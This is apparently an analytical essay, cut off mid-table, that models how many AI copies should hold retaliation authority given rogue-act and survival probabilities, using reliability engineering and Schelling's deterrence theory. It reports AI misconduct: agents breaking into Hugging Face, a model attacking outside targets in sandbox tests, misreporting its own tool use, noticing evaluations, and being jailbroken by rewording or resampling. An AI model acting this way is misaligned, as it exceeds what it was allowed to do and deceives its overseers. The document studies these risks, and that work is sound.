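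A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, objects that the largest improvements came in tests resembling the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. In one of those tests, the rate of attacks on a planted decoy fell from 55.4% to zero. In realistic work settings, according to the post, the newer model was only two or three times better. OpenAI's figures partly support this. The rate of misaligned outcomes in simulated workplaces fell from 8.0% to 3.0% when the models had instructions about when to ask for approval, but from 18.8% to 3.4% when they didn't. A fleet owner should give more weight to the smaller improvements, because a copy is unlikely to face exactly the situation its developers have just learned to test for.

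### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Simulations like OpenAI's can predict fairly common misbehaviour reasonably well. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared such forecasts with what later happened in ChatGPT, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

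An error of that size would be very serious for a fleet. If an owner believes *q* is 0.001 and it is really 0.021, the chance of an unauthorized act among 20 copies is 35% instead of 2%. The largest errors came mostly from mismatches between the simulation and the real system, which Williams and colleagues think engineers can reduce. But better engineering would not solve the problem of sample size. The researchers point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance that it does is under 10%).

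*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method for predicting failures that have never appeared in testing. The method relies on language models choosing their words partly at random. A query that gets a safe answer today may have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a harmful one, and researchers can measure this chance even if the harmful answer never appears in ordinary testing.

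The method starts with a set of perhaps 1,000 queries, drawn from the same source as the queries the model will face after release. For each query, the researchers estimate the probability of the bad behaviour. They can sample many answers and count the bad ones or, with less compute, calculate the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. They then rank the queries by probability and look at how fast it rises among the riskiest ones.

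Suppose the riskiest 1 query in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. Between these two levels of rarity, the exponent shrinks in size by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold step, it falls to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then have a failure probability of about 0.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 2%, though nobody has tested that many.

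The full version uses ten points instead of two. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Setting the share to 1/*n* gives the score to expect from the riskiest of *n* queries, and reversing the conversion turns that score into a failure probability. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. The far tail of many kinds of data approaches one of a few standard shapes, and this line describes one of them.

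The last step is to work out the chance that at least one of the *n* queries produces the behaviour:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

The individual probabilities come from the measured queries and, for the extreme tail, from the fitted line. The expression is the rogue formula with a separate probability for each query. It fits a real fleet better than a single *q* would, because copies in different places meet different situations. When all the probabilities are small, the fleet's risk is close to their sum, so one copy in a dangerous position can account for most of it.

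When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, they came within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases involving misuse, such as requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals. The chance of at least one failure was harder to forecast. Their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20.

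In a test closer to the case of a rogue copy, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different background instructions, such as acting as a medical or sales assistant. They then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying its own weights elsewhere. For the instruction most likely to produce the bad answer, the average forecast was off by 5 percentage points. This is encouraging, but as they acknowledge, a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do in an open-ended situation. The forecasts also reached at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, and the queries always came from the same source as the test.

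Later work has reduced the number of samples needed to measure small probabilities. Plain sampling is impractical for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), and a retaliatory fleet would need figures in that range or below. Angell and colleagues deliberately make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They collect those answers and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, so an answer that the unsafe version gives a thousand times as often counts for a thousandth as much. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

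The same experiments showed that a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply when asked again. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered each of 313 harmful requests once, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) cites theoretical results suggesting that safety training may never fully remove small probabilities of failure, and estimates the remaining probability for a model acting as an agent on a fixed input.

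In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviours without access to the model's internals. They split a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before, and a tester can estimate each step's probability from a modest sample. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models produce extremely long answers. They stress that this estimate applies only to the artificial set of prompts they defined, not to real use.

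A fleet owner could adapt any of these methods to simulated alerts and forged orders. The owner could then measure *q* instead of guessing it, but only for the simulated situations.

### Why a calm rate may not hold in a crisis

A retaliatory fleet spends nearly all its time in quiet periods, so nearly all the evidence about *q* will come from them, but the dangerous moments are the few when an attack seems likely.

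Small changes in a situation can greatly change a model's behaviour. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the target model. Llama-3.1-8B had about a one-in-eight-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The chance rose to 28% when the request was reworded to ask for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances".

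The risk also depends on the copies' instructions. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results appear in the OpenAI system card, gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. At those rates, the chance of at least one violation among 20 independent copies would be 92% under the first set of instructions and about 8% under the second. Nobody can be sure that the orders a copy has when a crisis begins will cover the situation it faces.

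A crisis also makes it harder for a copy to judge whether to retaliate. Evidence of an attack becomes ambiguous, so a smaller error can make retaliation look right. Anyone who would gain from a forged order has more reason to send one. There is also less time to decide, and in Payne's simulated crises a deadline made GPT-5.2 far more likely to use nuclear weapons.

When the rate changes over time, the exposure in the time formula is the sum of each rate multiplied by the time spent at it, so a short crisis can matter a lot. Suppose a fleet of 20 has a calm rate of 0.001 per copy per year, and the year includes a two-week crisis. If the crisis raises the rate a hundredfold, the chance of an unauthorized act that year goes from 2% to 9%. If it raises the rate a thousandfold, the chance is 54%, and those two weeks carry as much risk as 38 years of calm. These multipliers are illustrations, and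 nobody knows the right one, but it would probably apply to every copy at once.

More testing in calm conditions won't reveal behaviour that appears only when conditions change. Williams and colleagues note that world events can make past conversations a poor guide to future ones, and Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts. Longer unsupervised operation alone can expose new behaviour. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model showed unwanted behaviour that existing evaluations had not captured.

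The alternative is to test copies in simulated crises. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 simulations without a failure to show that a copy has no more than a 0.001 chance of going rogue in a crisis. Each simulation would also have to be realistic enough that the copy behaves as it would in a real crisis, which may be harder to achieve. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage and found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence either way.

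## The best number of copies when failures are independent

Even an owner who knew *s* and *q* exactly would still have to decide how many copies to keep. A larger fleet is more likely to retaliate after an attack and also more likely to contain a rogue copy, so the choice depends on how bad each failure would be. Let *B* be the cost of an unauthorized act. Let *A* be the cost of having nothing left to retaliate with after an attack, multiplied by the chance that an attack comes at all. For *n* independent copies, the expected loss is

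L(*n*) = *A*(1 − *s*)ⁿ + *B*[1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ]

One more copy makes up for a failed retaliation only if an attack disables the other *n* and misses the new one, which has probability *s*(1 − *s*)ⁿ. It causes an unauthorized act that would not have happened anyway only if the other *n* follow orders and the new one doesn't, which has probability *q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ. Another copy therefore helps only while

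*A* · *s*(1 − *s*)ⁿ > *B* · *q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The left side shrinks much faster than the right as the fleet grows, so at some size the inequality fails. Dividing both sides by *Bq*(1 − *s*)ⁿ and taking logarithms shows where:

*n*\* = ln(*As* / *Bq*) / ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *s*)), rounded up

The formula assumes that *s* is larger than *q*. A result below zero means that the owner should keep no copies.

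With *s* = 0.3, *q* = 0.001 and *A* equal to *B*, the formula gives 5.70 / 0.356, or 16.04, so the best fleet has 17 copies. It leaves a 0.23% chance of no retaliation and a 1.69% chance of a rogue act. These chances differ so much, even though the owner minds the two failures equally, because the best fleet size depends on the effect of the last copy. The seventeenth lowers the chance of no retaliation by 0.100 percentage points and raises the chance of a rogue act by 0.098.

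Small mistakes about fleet size barely change the expected loss, which is 1.92% of *B* with 17 copies and stays below 2.1% for any fleet from 14 to 20. For larger mistakes, having too few copies is worse than having too many. Seven too few would double the loss to 3.8%, while seven too many would raise it only to 2.4%.

### How the answer changes with the costs

Setting *A* equal to *B* is a strong assumption, because *A* already includes the chance of an attack. If that chance is 1%, *A* = *B* means that failing to retaliate would be a hundred times as bad as retaliating without orders. An owner who thinks the two would be equally bad should use *A* = 0.01*B*, which reduces the best fleet from 17 copies to 4. If the chance of an attack is 0.1%, the best fleet has no copies, because the first copy would reduce the expected loss from failing to retaliate by 0.03% of *B* but add 0.1% of *B*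 in rogue risk.

The table gives the best fleet size for *s* = 0.3.

| *A* / *B* | *q* = 0.01 | *q* = 0.001 | *q* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 29 | 36 |
| 10 | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| 1 | 10 | 17 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each tenfold change in the cost ratio changes the best number of copies by only six or seven, until that number reaches zero. Each new copy is only 0.7 times as useful as the one before it, while its rogue risk hardly changes. If *A* becomes ten times larger, the owner should keep adding copies until their usefulness has fallen by another factor of ten. That takes six or seven more copies, because 0.7 to the power of six or seven is about a tenth. This is why the cost ratio appears only inside a logarithm in the formula.

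Nobody can say exactly how bad either catastrophe would be, but an owner who gets the ratio of their harms wrong by a factor of two will have only about two copies too many or too few. The exception is when the ratio is so low that it's unclear whether to have a fleet at all. If the two failures are equally bad, the first copy is worth having only if the chance of an attack is above *q*/*s*, or about one in 300.

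The length of the period hardly matters either. Over ten years instead of one, an attack is about ten times as likely, but so is an unauthorized act by any given copy. In the table, this means moving up one row and left one column, which usually leaves the best number of copies unchanged. A 1% chance of attack with *q* = 0.001 calls for 4 copies, as does a 10% chance with *q* = 0.01. So an owner needs to know how often attacks are likely to come compared with how often a copy goes rogue.

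The survival probability has a much larger effect. With *A* = *B* and *q* = 0.001, the best fleet has 9 copies and an expected loss of 1.1% of *B* if *s* is 0.5, but 45 copies and an expected loss of 5.3% of *B* if *s* is 0.1. Making each copy harder to disable therefore reduces both dangers, because the owner gets more reliable retaliation from fewer copies.

Choosing the best number of copies cannot make up for their unreliability. If *q* is really 0.021, as in the calculator-hacking example, 17 copies give an expected loss of 30.5% of *B*. The best number would then be 8, which would still give an expected loss of 21.4%.

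Some owners may not want to put a number on how bad an unauthorized act would be. *Linear Programming and the Reliability of Multicomponent Systems*, a paper on parts that may fail to operate or may operate too early, instead makes the system as reliable as possible subject to a limit on how unsafe it can be. For the fleet, a limit of 1% on the chance of an unauthorized act allows 10 copies, which leaves a 2.8% chance of no retaliation. But choosing a limit still implies a judgment about how bad an unauthorized act would be. Ten copies is the best number only if *A* is between about 8% and 12% of *B*, so an owner who chooses the 1% limit is acting as if that were true.

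### Relays that fail open or closed

Engineers worked out the same balance for electrical switches. A relay is a switch that closes when it receives a signal. It can fail by staying open when it should close, or by closing when it should stay open. According to *An Optimizing Method in System Reliability with Failure-Modes by Implicit Enumeration Algorithm* (Gen, Okuno and Shinofuji, 1976), a weak signal or a contact oxidized in damp air can stop a switch from closing, while vibration or a voltage surge can close it at the wrong time. Gen, Okuno and Shinofuji credit Barlow, Hunter and Proschan with finding, in 1963, the best number of spare units when units can fail in two ways.

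If an engineer wires several relays in parallel, current flows when any one of them closes. Each added relay makes the circuit more likely to carry current when it should, but also more likely to carry current when it shouldn't. A relay that fails to close corresponds to a copy that an attack has disabled, and one that closes without a signal corresponds to a rogue copy.

If each relay has probability *q*₀ of failing to close and *q*ₛ of closing wrongly, the chance that *n* relays in parallel work properly is

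(1 − *q*ₛ)ⁿ − *q*₀ⁿ

This expression and its maximum appear in *System Reliability Concepts*, a chapter of Hoang Pham's textbook *System Software Reliability*. Replacing the chapter's *q*₀ with 1 − *s* and its *q*ₛ with *q* gives the formula for *n*\* when *A* = *B*.

With relays, the best number is usually small. Suppose each relay fails to close 10% of the time and closes wrongly 5% of the time. A single relay works 85.0% of the time, two work 89.3%, and three work 85.6%. Four work only 81.4% of the time, which is worse than a single relay. According to *System Reliability Concepts*, one relay is best if it is more likely to close wrongly than to fail to close, and two are best for most other practical values. A retaliatory fleet needs more copies because an enemy is trying to destroy it. A copy with *s* = 0.3 fails to respond to 70% of attacks, a far higher failure rate than engineers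 would accept in a relay.

The two kinds of failure are seldom equally harmful. Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, allows for this in a related problem, where the designer has a fixed number of parts and chooses how many must close for the system to close. Sah weights the loss from each kind of failure by how often the situation that allows it arises, just as *A* includes the chance of an attack. The ratio of these weighted losses again affects the answer only through its logarithm.

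Spare relays can be wired in series as well as in parallel. *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* (Moore and Shannon, 1956) studies how to build dependable circuits by connecting enough undependable relays in the right way. When two relays are wired in series, current flows only if both close, so a single relay that closes wrongly does no harm. The equivalent for a fleet is a quorum rule, under which several copies must agree before the fleet acts. *n*\* applies to a fleet without such a rule, where any copy can act alone.

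### When a military spare is worth its cost

Arguments about redundancy in armed forces have usually been about money. Donald Rumsfeld, as US secretary of defense, said that a person doing a redundant task contributes nothing to defense, while the military analyst Frederick Kagan called redundancy "inherently a virtue in war". Blanken and Lepore (2012) quote both in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* and try to work out when each is right.

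In their simplest case, a commander has a task that one successful unit is enough to complete, and each unit succeeds independently with probability *p*. A second unit makes a difference only when the first fails and the second succeeds, so it is worth sending if

(1 − *p*)*p* × value of success > cost of the second unit

This is the test for adding a copy to a fleet that already has one, except that the drawback of the extra unit is its cost instead of the risk that it goes rogue. A fleet owner faces both. Suppose that each copy's running cost equals the expected harm from its rogue risk, which is 0.1% of *B* in the running example. With *A* = *B*, the best number of copies then falls from 17 to 15.

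The condition doesn't favour either side of the argument in general. A spare that would be wasteful when the task matters little can be well worth having when failure would be a disaster, and Kagan's position is strongest there. But a unit that might start a war by itself is more dangerous than a spare tank or radio. Kagan's rule fails for a force made of such units, because each extra copy beyond *n*\* does more harm than good even if it is free.

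Blanken and Lepore reserve the term "true redundancy" for identical units when only the best result counts. A fleet of copies fits that definition. They classify the American nuclear triad of bombers, submarines and land-based missiles separately, as "mission overlap", because the three systems differ. Planners pay extra for that variety so that no single enemy tactic can defeat all three. On this account, the differences between the systems make their failures independent. The formula for *n*\* assumes independent failures, but copies of one model don't have those differences.

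Blanken and Lepore also list disobedience as a reason to add units. The early Soviet army had political commissars countersign its officers' orders, and Hitler, who distrusted his generals, built up the Waffen-SS as a second army. A parallel force can replace troops who refuse to fight, but it cannot call back a missile. A countersignature is more relevant to a retaliatory fleet because it comes before the act, but Blanken and Lepore note that such political control also took away some of Soviet commanders' authority and freedom of action.

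### If retaliation helps nobody

The loss function counts a failure to retaliate as a harm in itself, which is open to doubt. Once an attack has happened, retaliation may kill a great many people without restoring anything the defender has lost. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) that carrying out strategic threats usually hurts both sides, and that their purpose is "deterrence ex ante, not revenge ex post".

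Retaliation could still destroy weapons that the attacker has not yet used, or discourage another state from trying the same thing. If it would do neither, a fleet does good only by preventing the attack. It is then a mistake to treat *A* as a fixed number, because *A* includes the chance of an attack, which the fleet is meant to lower.

The example with *A* = 0.01*B* shows how this can go wrong. The formula gives 4 copies, and an attacker would have a 24% chance of disabling all of them. By the attack condition Tan uses, attacking this fleet is worthwhile if the prize is worth more than about 3.2 times the damage from retaliation. If an attacker wants something worth ten times the damage, the chance of attack might therefore be far above the 1% the owner assumed when choosing 4 copies. A slightly larger fleet might have prevented the attack.

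If only deterrence counts, and the owner knows what it takes to deter, the best fleet is either the smallest one that deters or no fleet at all. A smaller fleet carries a rogue risk and prevents nothing, while each copy beyond the number that deters adds risk for no benefit. For a prize worth ten times the damage, the smallest fleet that deters has 7 copies and a 0.7% chance of an unauthorized act. It is worth having if the expected harm from the attacks it prevents is more than 0.7% of *B*. If being attacked would be as bad as an unauthorized act, this means the chance of attack without a fleet must be above 0.7%.

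In practice the owner won't know exactly how much the attacker wants the prize. Suppose it is equally likely to be worth 1, 10 or 100 times the damage, so that deterring the attacker takes 2, 7 or 13 copies. Suppose also that being attacked is as bad as an unauthorized act, and that without a deterrent the chance of attack is 1%. The best fleet then has 2 copies, which deter only the least determined attacker. If the chance of attack is 2%, the best fleet has 13. Doubling the chance of attack adds 11 copies here, whereas doubling *A* in the original formula adds about two because of the logarithm. An owner who cares only about deterrence therefore can't assume that a small error in the estimated threat will have a small effect on the best number of copies.

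Schelling reached a similar conclusion about threats that can go off by accident. A fiercer watchdog is more likely to bite trespassers, and also more likely to bite people who are not trespassing. Suppose the target gains 1 by defying a threat and loses *X* if the threat goes off. The threatener gains 1 if the target complies and loses *Y* if the threat goes off. Let *r* be the chance that the threat goes off when the target defies it, and *ar* the chance that it goes off by accident even though the target would have complied.

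The target complies if defying has a negative expected value, so that (1 − *r*) − *rX* < 0. The threat is worth making if (1 − *ar*) − *arY* > 0. Both are true only when

1 / (1 + *X*) < *r* < 1 / (*a*(1 + *Y*))

If *X* and *Y* are both 9 and accidents are half as likely as deliberate punishment, *r* has to be between 10% and 20%. The best choice is just above 10%, because a higher *r* raises the risk of an accident without making the target more willing to comply. If accidents are as likely as punishment, no value of *r* works, and the threatener should not make a threat.

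Schelling assumes that the ratio *a* stays the same as the threat gets stronger, but for a fleet it rises with the number of copies. The chance of a rogue act is 0.3% of the chance of retaliation with one copy, 1.7% with 17 copies and 9.5% with 100. The ratio rises because the chance of retaliation can't exceed 100%, so once retaliation is nearly certain, extra copies mainly increase the chance of a rogue act.

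An attacker who knows that retaliation would help nobody may also expect the defender to hold back. Extra copies can't fix that, and making retaliation automatic may increase *q*, for the same reason that pre-delegation is risky.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

The argument so far treats every chance of an unauthorized act as harmful. In his chapter "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", Schelling argues that some of that risk can deter an opponent.

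He starts with a threat that nobody would want to carry out. Soviet leaders might have doubted that the United States would deliberately begin an all-out nuclear war over a small act of aggression. But aggression raises tension and puts forces on alert, and a false alarm, a mechanical failure or somebody's panic could then start a war. Soviet leaders would have to take that danger seriously even if they were sure that no American president would choose war. The threat is believable because the threatener does not fully control the final decision.

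In one of his examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. For the threat to work, the driver has to create a real risk of a crash and accept that risk until the hitchhiker gives in. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the threat would fail because nobody would believe the driver would go that fast.

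Partial risk also leaves room for error. If a defender threatens certain war and the opponent can't or won't stop, the defender must either start the war or lose credibility. A defender who creates a one-in-twenty chance of war instead, and has misjudged the opponent, will still avoid war nineteen times out of twenty. Avoiding it once doesn't prove that the danger was imaginary.

A retaliatory fleet could create such a risk without anyone intending it, if its copies are more likely to go rogue in a crisis. If each copy in a fleet of 17 goes rogue at a rate of 0.001 per year in calm times, and a two-week crisis raises that rate a hundredfold, the chance of an unauthorized act during those two weeks rises from about 0.07% to 6%. An opponent thinking of provoking the crisis would then face an expected loss of 6% of the damage the fleet could do. That might be enough to discourage a minor provocation,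 which the owner would never deliberately retaliate against.

However, only the increase in *q* during a crisis deters. An opponent faces the risk of an unauthorized act in calm times no matter how well it behaves, so that part of *q* gives it no reason to behave well and only does harm. The increase helps only if the opponent knows about it and believes it can avoid the added risk by backing off. The owner faces the same risk and, as Schelling acknowledges, can't reduce it for itself without also reducing it for the opponent. Safety work that made copies equally reliable in calm and crisis would also remove this source of deterrence.

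The argument depends on the possibility that leaders can lose control of events. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, from a scholarly forum on international security, says Schelling's strategy assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war, and cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's warning against lofty abstractions. If wars rarely start inadvertently, the threat is weaker than it looks.

A more serious objection is that a force that may go off by itself gives the opponent a reason to attack it first. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, applies Schelling's idea to a possible conflict over Taiwan and warns that this approach to deterrence may be unstable. Schelling notes that in a crisis, each side's fear that the other may strike first adds to the pressure to act quickly.

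The strength of this objection depends on how easy the fleet is to disable. Two copies with *s* = 0.3 are just enough to deter an attack when the prize is worth as much as the damage from retaliation, because the attacker has a 49% chance of disabling both and a 51% chance of suffering retaliation. Suppose a two-week crisis raises the rogue rate a thousandfold. Waiting out the crisis then carries a 7% chance of suffering the same damage, so attacking adds only 44 percentage points to the risk in return for a 49% chance of the prize. The higher rogue rate has therefore made the attack worthwhile.

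With 17 copies, the chance of an unauthorized act in the same crisis is much higher, at 48%. Attacking the fleet would be a poor way to escape that danger, because at least one copy would survive 99.8% of the time. An opponent would do better to end the crisis, as Schelling intended. Leaving something to chance is therefore most likely to backfire for an owner with a small or vulnerable fleet, who may also be the most tempted to rely on it.

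## The effect of failures shared by all copies

The best fleet size is 17 if the copies fail independently. But one intrusion tool may disable every copy, and one forged order may deceive them all. To allow for this, let the survival probability *S* and the rogue probability *Q* be random quantities that can differ from one attack to the next but are the same for every copy in the fleet. For given values of *S* and *Q*, the copies still behave independently. The averages stay at *s* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.001, so a single copy is as reliable as before.

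### Why correlation hurts "always" and helps "never"

Suppose *S* is 0.6 in half of all attacks and zero in the other half. A fleet of two copies loses both in 16% of the first kind of attack and in all of the second, or 58% of attacks overall. If each copy independently had a 0.3 chance of surviving, the fleet would lose both in 49% of attacks.

The general rule is Jensen's inequality: the average height of a curve that bends upward is at least its height at the average point. The chance of losing all *n* copies is (1 − *S*)ⁿ, and the chance that none goes rogue is (1 − *Q*)ⁿ. Both curves bend upward when there are two or more copies. Writing E for the average,

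E[(1 − *S*)ⁿ] ≥ (1 − *s*)ⁿ

E[(1 − *Q*)ⁿ] ≥ (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Shared variation in *S* therefore hurts the owner by making it more likely that no copy survives, while shared variation in *Q* helps the owner by making it more likely that no copy goes rogue.

Li (2026) proves a version of this for AI agents that analyse network attacks in stages, in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*. Positive correlation between failures makes a chain of stages less likely to fail, because any one failure breaks the chain, but it makes a redundant system more likely to fail, because that system fails only if every part does. A retaliatory fleet is like the redundant system when an attack comes, since one working copy is enough to retaliate, and like the chain the rest of the time, since one rogue copy is enough to cause a failure.

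The two effects differ greatly in size. With 17 copies, perfect correlation lowers the chance of retaliation from 99.8% to 30%. It raises the chance that no copy goes rogue only from 98.3% to 99.9%, because that chance was already close to 100%.

Correlation can also be negative, which reverses both effects. An attacker who uses an attempt on one copy has fewer left for the others, which is why a 21st copy guaranteed a survivor against 20 attempts. An attack that can hit every copy without using extra attempts is not limited in this way.

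### Rarer rogue acts that involve more copies

With 17 independent copies, the chance that at least one goes rogue is 1.69%, and in 99.2% of those cases only one does. If the copies are perfectly correlated, the chance falls to 0.1%, but all 17 go rogue together. The expected number of rogue copies is 0.017 in both cases.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how harm grows with the number of copies that act. If the victim would respond to any launch with its full arsenal, the first rogue copy causes nearly all the harm, and correlation cuts the expected harm to about a seventeenth. If each copy destroys one target and the victim holds back, harm is proportional to the number of copies, and correlation does not change the expected harm.

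Harm could also grow faster than the number of copies. A country that could rebuild after losing one city might not recover from losing seventeen, and seventeen simultaneous launches would look like a deliberate attack, while one might pass for an accident. If harm rises with the square of the number of copies that fail, perfect correlation makes the expected harm about 17 times as high as it would be if the copies failed independently. An owner who fears an unrecoverable catastrophe more than a series of smaller ones should not count correlation as a safety benefit.

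Correlated failures also weaken deterrence. On average 5.1 of the 17 copies survive an attack, whether or not their failures are correlated, so an attacker expects the same damage if each survivor does a fixed amount. But the chance of escaping retaliation rises from 0.2% when failures are independent to 70% when they are perfectly correlated. Under the attack condition, with no cost of attacking, the independent fleet deters an attacker unless the prize is worth about 2,200 times the damage from one survivor. The perfectly correlated fleet stops deterring once the prize is worth 7.3 times that damage.

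### When one attack can disable every copy

Perfect correlation is an extreme case. A more plausible model has a shared cause that operates in some attacks and not in others. Suppose half of all attacks exploit a flaw in the common weights and disable every copy. For *s* to stay at 0.3 overall, each copy must survive the other attacks with probability 0.6, and

R(*n*) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.4ⁿ)

However many copies the owner adds, the chance of retaliation can't exceed 50%. Five copies already reach 49.5%.

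More generally, let *c* be the chance that an attack disables every copy. Each copy then survives the remaining attacks with probability *s*/(1 − *c*), and the best number of copies is

*n*\* = ln(*As* / *Bq*) / ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *s*/(1 − *c*))), rounded up

The numerator is the same as for independent copies because the first copy is worth as much as before, but the denominator is larger because each further copy uses up the remaining benefit faster. When *c* is 0.5, each copy cuts the chance of losing everything in a survivable attack by 60%, compared with 30% for an independent copy. With *A* = *B* and rogue acts still independent, the best fleet size falls from 17 copies to 7.

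| Chance that an attack disables every copy | Highest possible chance of retaliation | Best number of copies | Expected loss, as a share of *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 17 | 1.9% |
| 10% | 90% | 15 | 11.7% |
| 30% | 70% | 11 | 31.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 7 | 50.8% |
| 70% | 30% | 1 | 70.1% |

Choosing the best number of copies does little to reduce the loss from shared failures. When *c* is 0.5, an owner who overlooks the shared cause and keeps 17 copies has an expected loss of 51.7%, compared with 50.8% for the best number. Removing the shared cause would reduce the expected loss by almost 49 percentage points.

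Eliminating failures shared by all copies would restore deterrence. Seven independent copies were enough to deter an attack on a prize worth ten times the damage from retaliation. But when a shared flaw lets half of all attacks disable every copy, the attacker's chance of success is above one half however many copies there are, so attacking is worthwhile whenever the prize is worth at least as much as the damage. An attacker who can find out in advance whether the flaw exists does even better, because it can attack only when it expects to disable the whole fleet.

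A shared cause of rogue acts slightly increases the best fleet size. Suppose that half of each copy's rogue probability comes from events that affect every copy at once, such as a forged order that the whole fleet accepts. The chance of a rogue act among 17 copies falls from 1.69% to 0.90%, and the best fleet grows from 17 to 18. The chance that every copy acts at once is now at least 0.05% for any fleet size, compared with 1 in 10⁵¹ for 17 independent copies. If half of attacks also disable every copy, the best fleet has 7 copies, whether or not rogue acts share a cause.

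### What engineers call the beta factor

Reliability engineers have long used a similar model, which splits each component's failures into independent ones and common-cause events that disable the whole group. The common-cause share is called the beta factor. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is still the default way to model common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electronic control systems. In the example above, a copy is lost in 70% of attacks, and the shared cause accounts for 50 of those 70 percentage points, so the beta factor is about 0.71.

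Engineers usually work with much smaller values. IEC 61508 gives a range of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics of deliberately different designs, as Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) note in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* Even at 0.05, a shared cause would disable the fleet in 3.5% of attacks, which rules out the 99.9% chance of retaliation that 20 independent copies would provide. Identical AI copies could do much worse because, unlike electronic components, they face an enemy searching for a fault they all share.

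Siopa, Garção and Silva (2013), in *Component redundancy allocation in optimal cost preventive maintenance scheduling*, worked out how a beta factor changes the best number of spares when the aim is to minimize costs. If *f* is the chance that a component fails, the chance that all *n* fail is

β*f* + (1 − β)*f*ⁿ

The first term does not depend on *n*, so extra components can't reduce it. For a system that needs one working component, setting β = 0.1 lowered the best number of components from two to one in one of the nine cases compared and left it unchanged in the other eight. Costs rose in most cases. In the fleet model, a beta factor of 0.1 reduces the best number of copies only from 17 to 15.

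Several recent papers on AI agents use these formulas, often under the name "common shock". Ghanem and Al-Bander apply one such formula to auditing, where several AI auditors built from the same components as the system they audit may all miss the same fault. Adding auditors reduces the chance that a fault escapes, but never below the chance of the shared miss. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives the usual reason to expect such misses: agents with the same base model and prompt often make the same systematic errors.

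A small shared cause can outweigh a large gain from redundancy. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that asks several models the same question and takes a majority vote. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million actions from models that each err 5% of the time, and a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of different model families. At that correlation, the paper's formula for correlated errors allows an error rate of up to 0.4%, about 1,200 times the reported rate. Adding models shrinks the independent part of the error to almost nothing but leaves a shared part of up to 0.08 × 5%.

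### Why the correlation between two copies is not enough

An owner with three or more copies cannot calculate the ceiling on retaliation from the correlations between pairs of copies. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that groups of three or more models can have the same individual error rates and pairwise correlations but differ in how often all the models fail together.

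Three imaginary fleets show how large the difference can be. In each, a copy survives 30% of attacks and the correlation between any two copies is 3/7, or about 0.43.

- In the first fleet, half of all attacks disable every copy, as before.
- In the second, three attacks in seven give every copy the same fate: all survive with probability 0.3, and otherwise all fail. In the other four, the copies are independent.
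- In the third, *S* varies smoothly from attack to attack, following a beta distribution, and no attack is certain to disable everything.

| Copies | First fleet | Second fleet | Third fleet |
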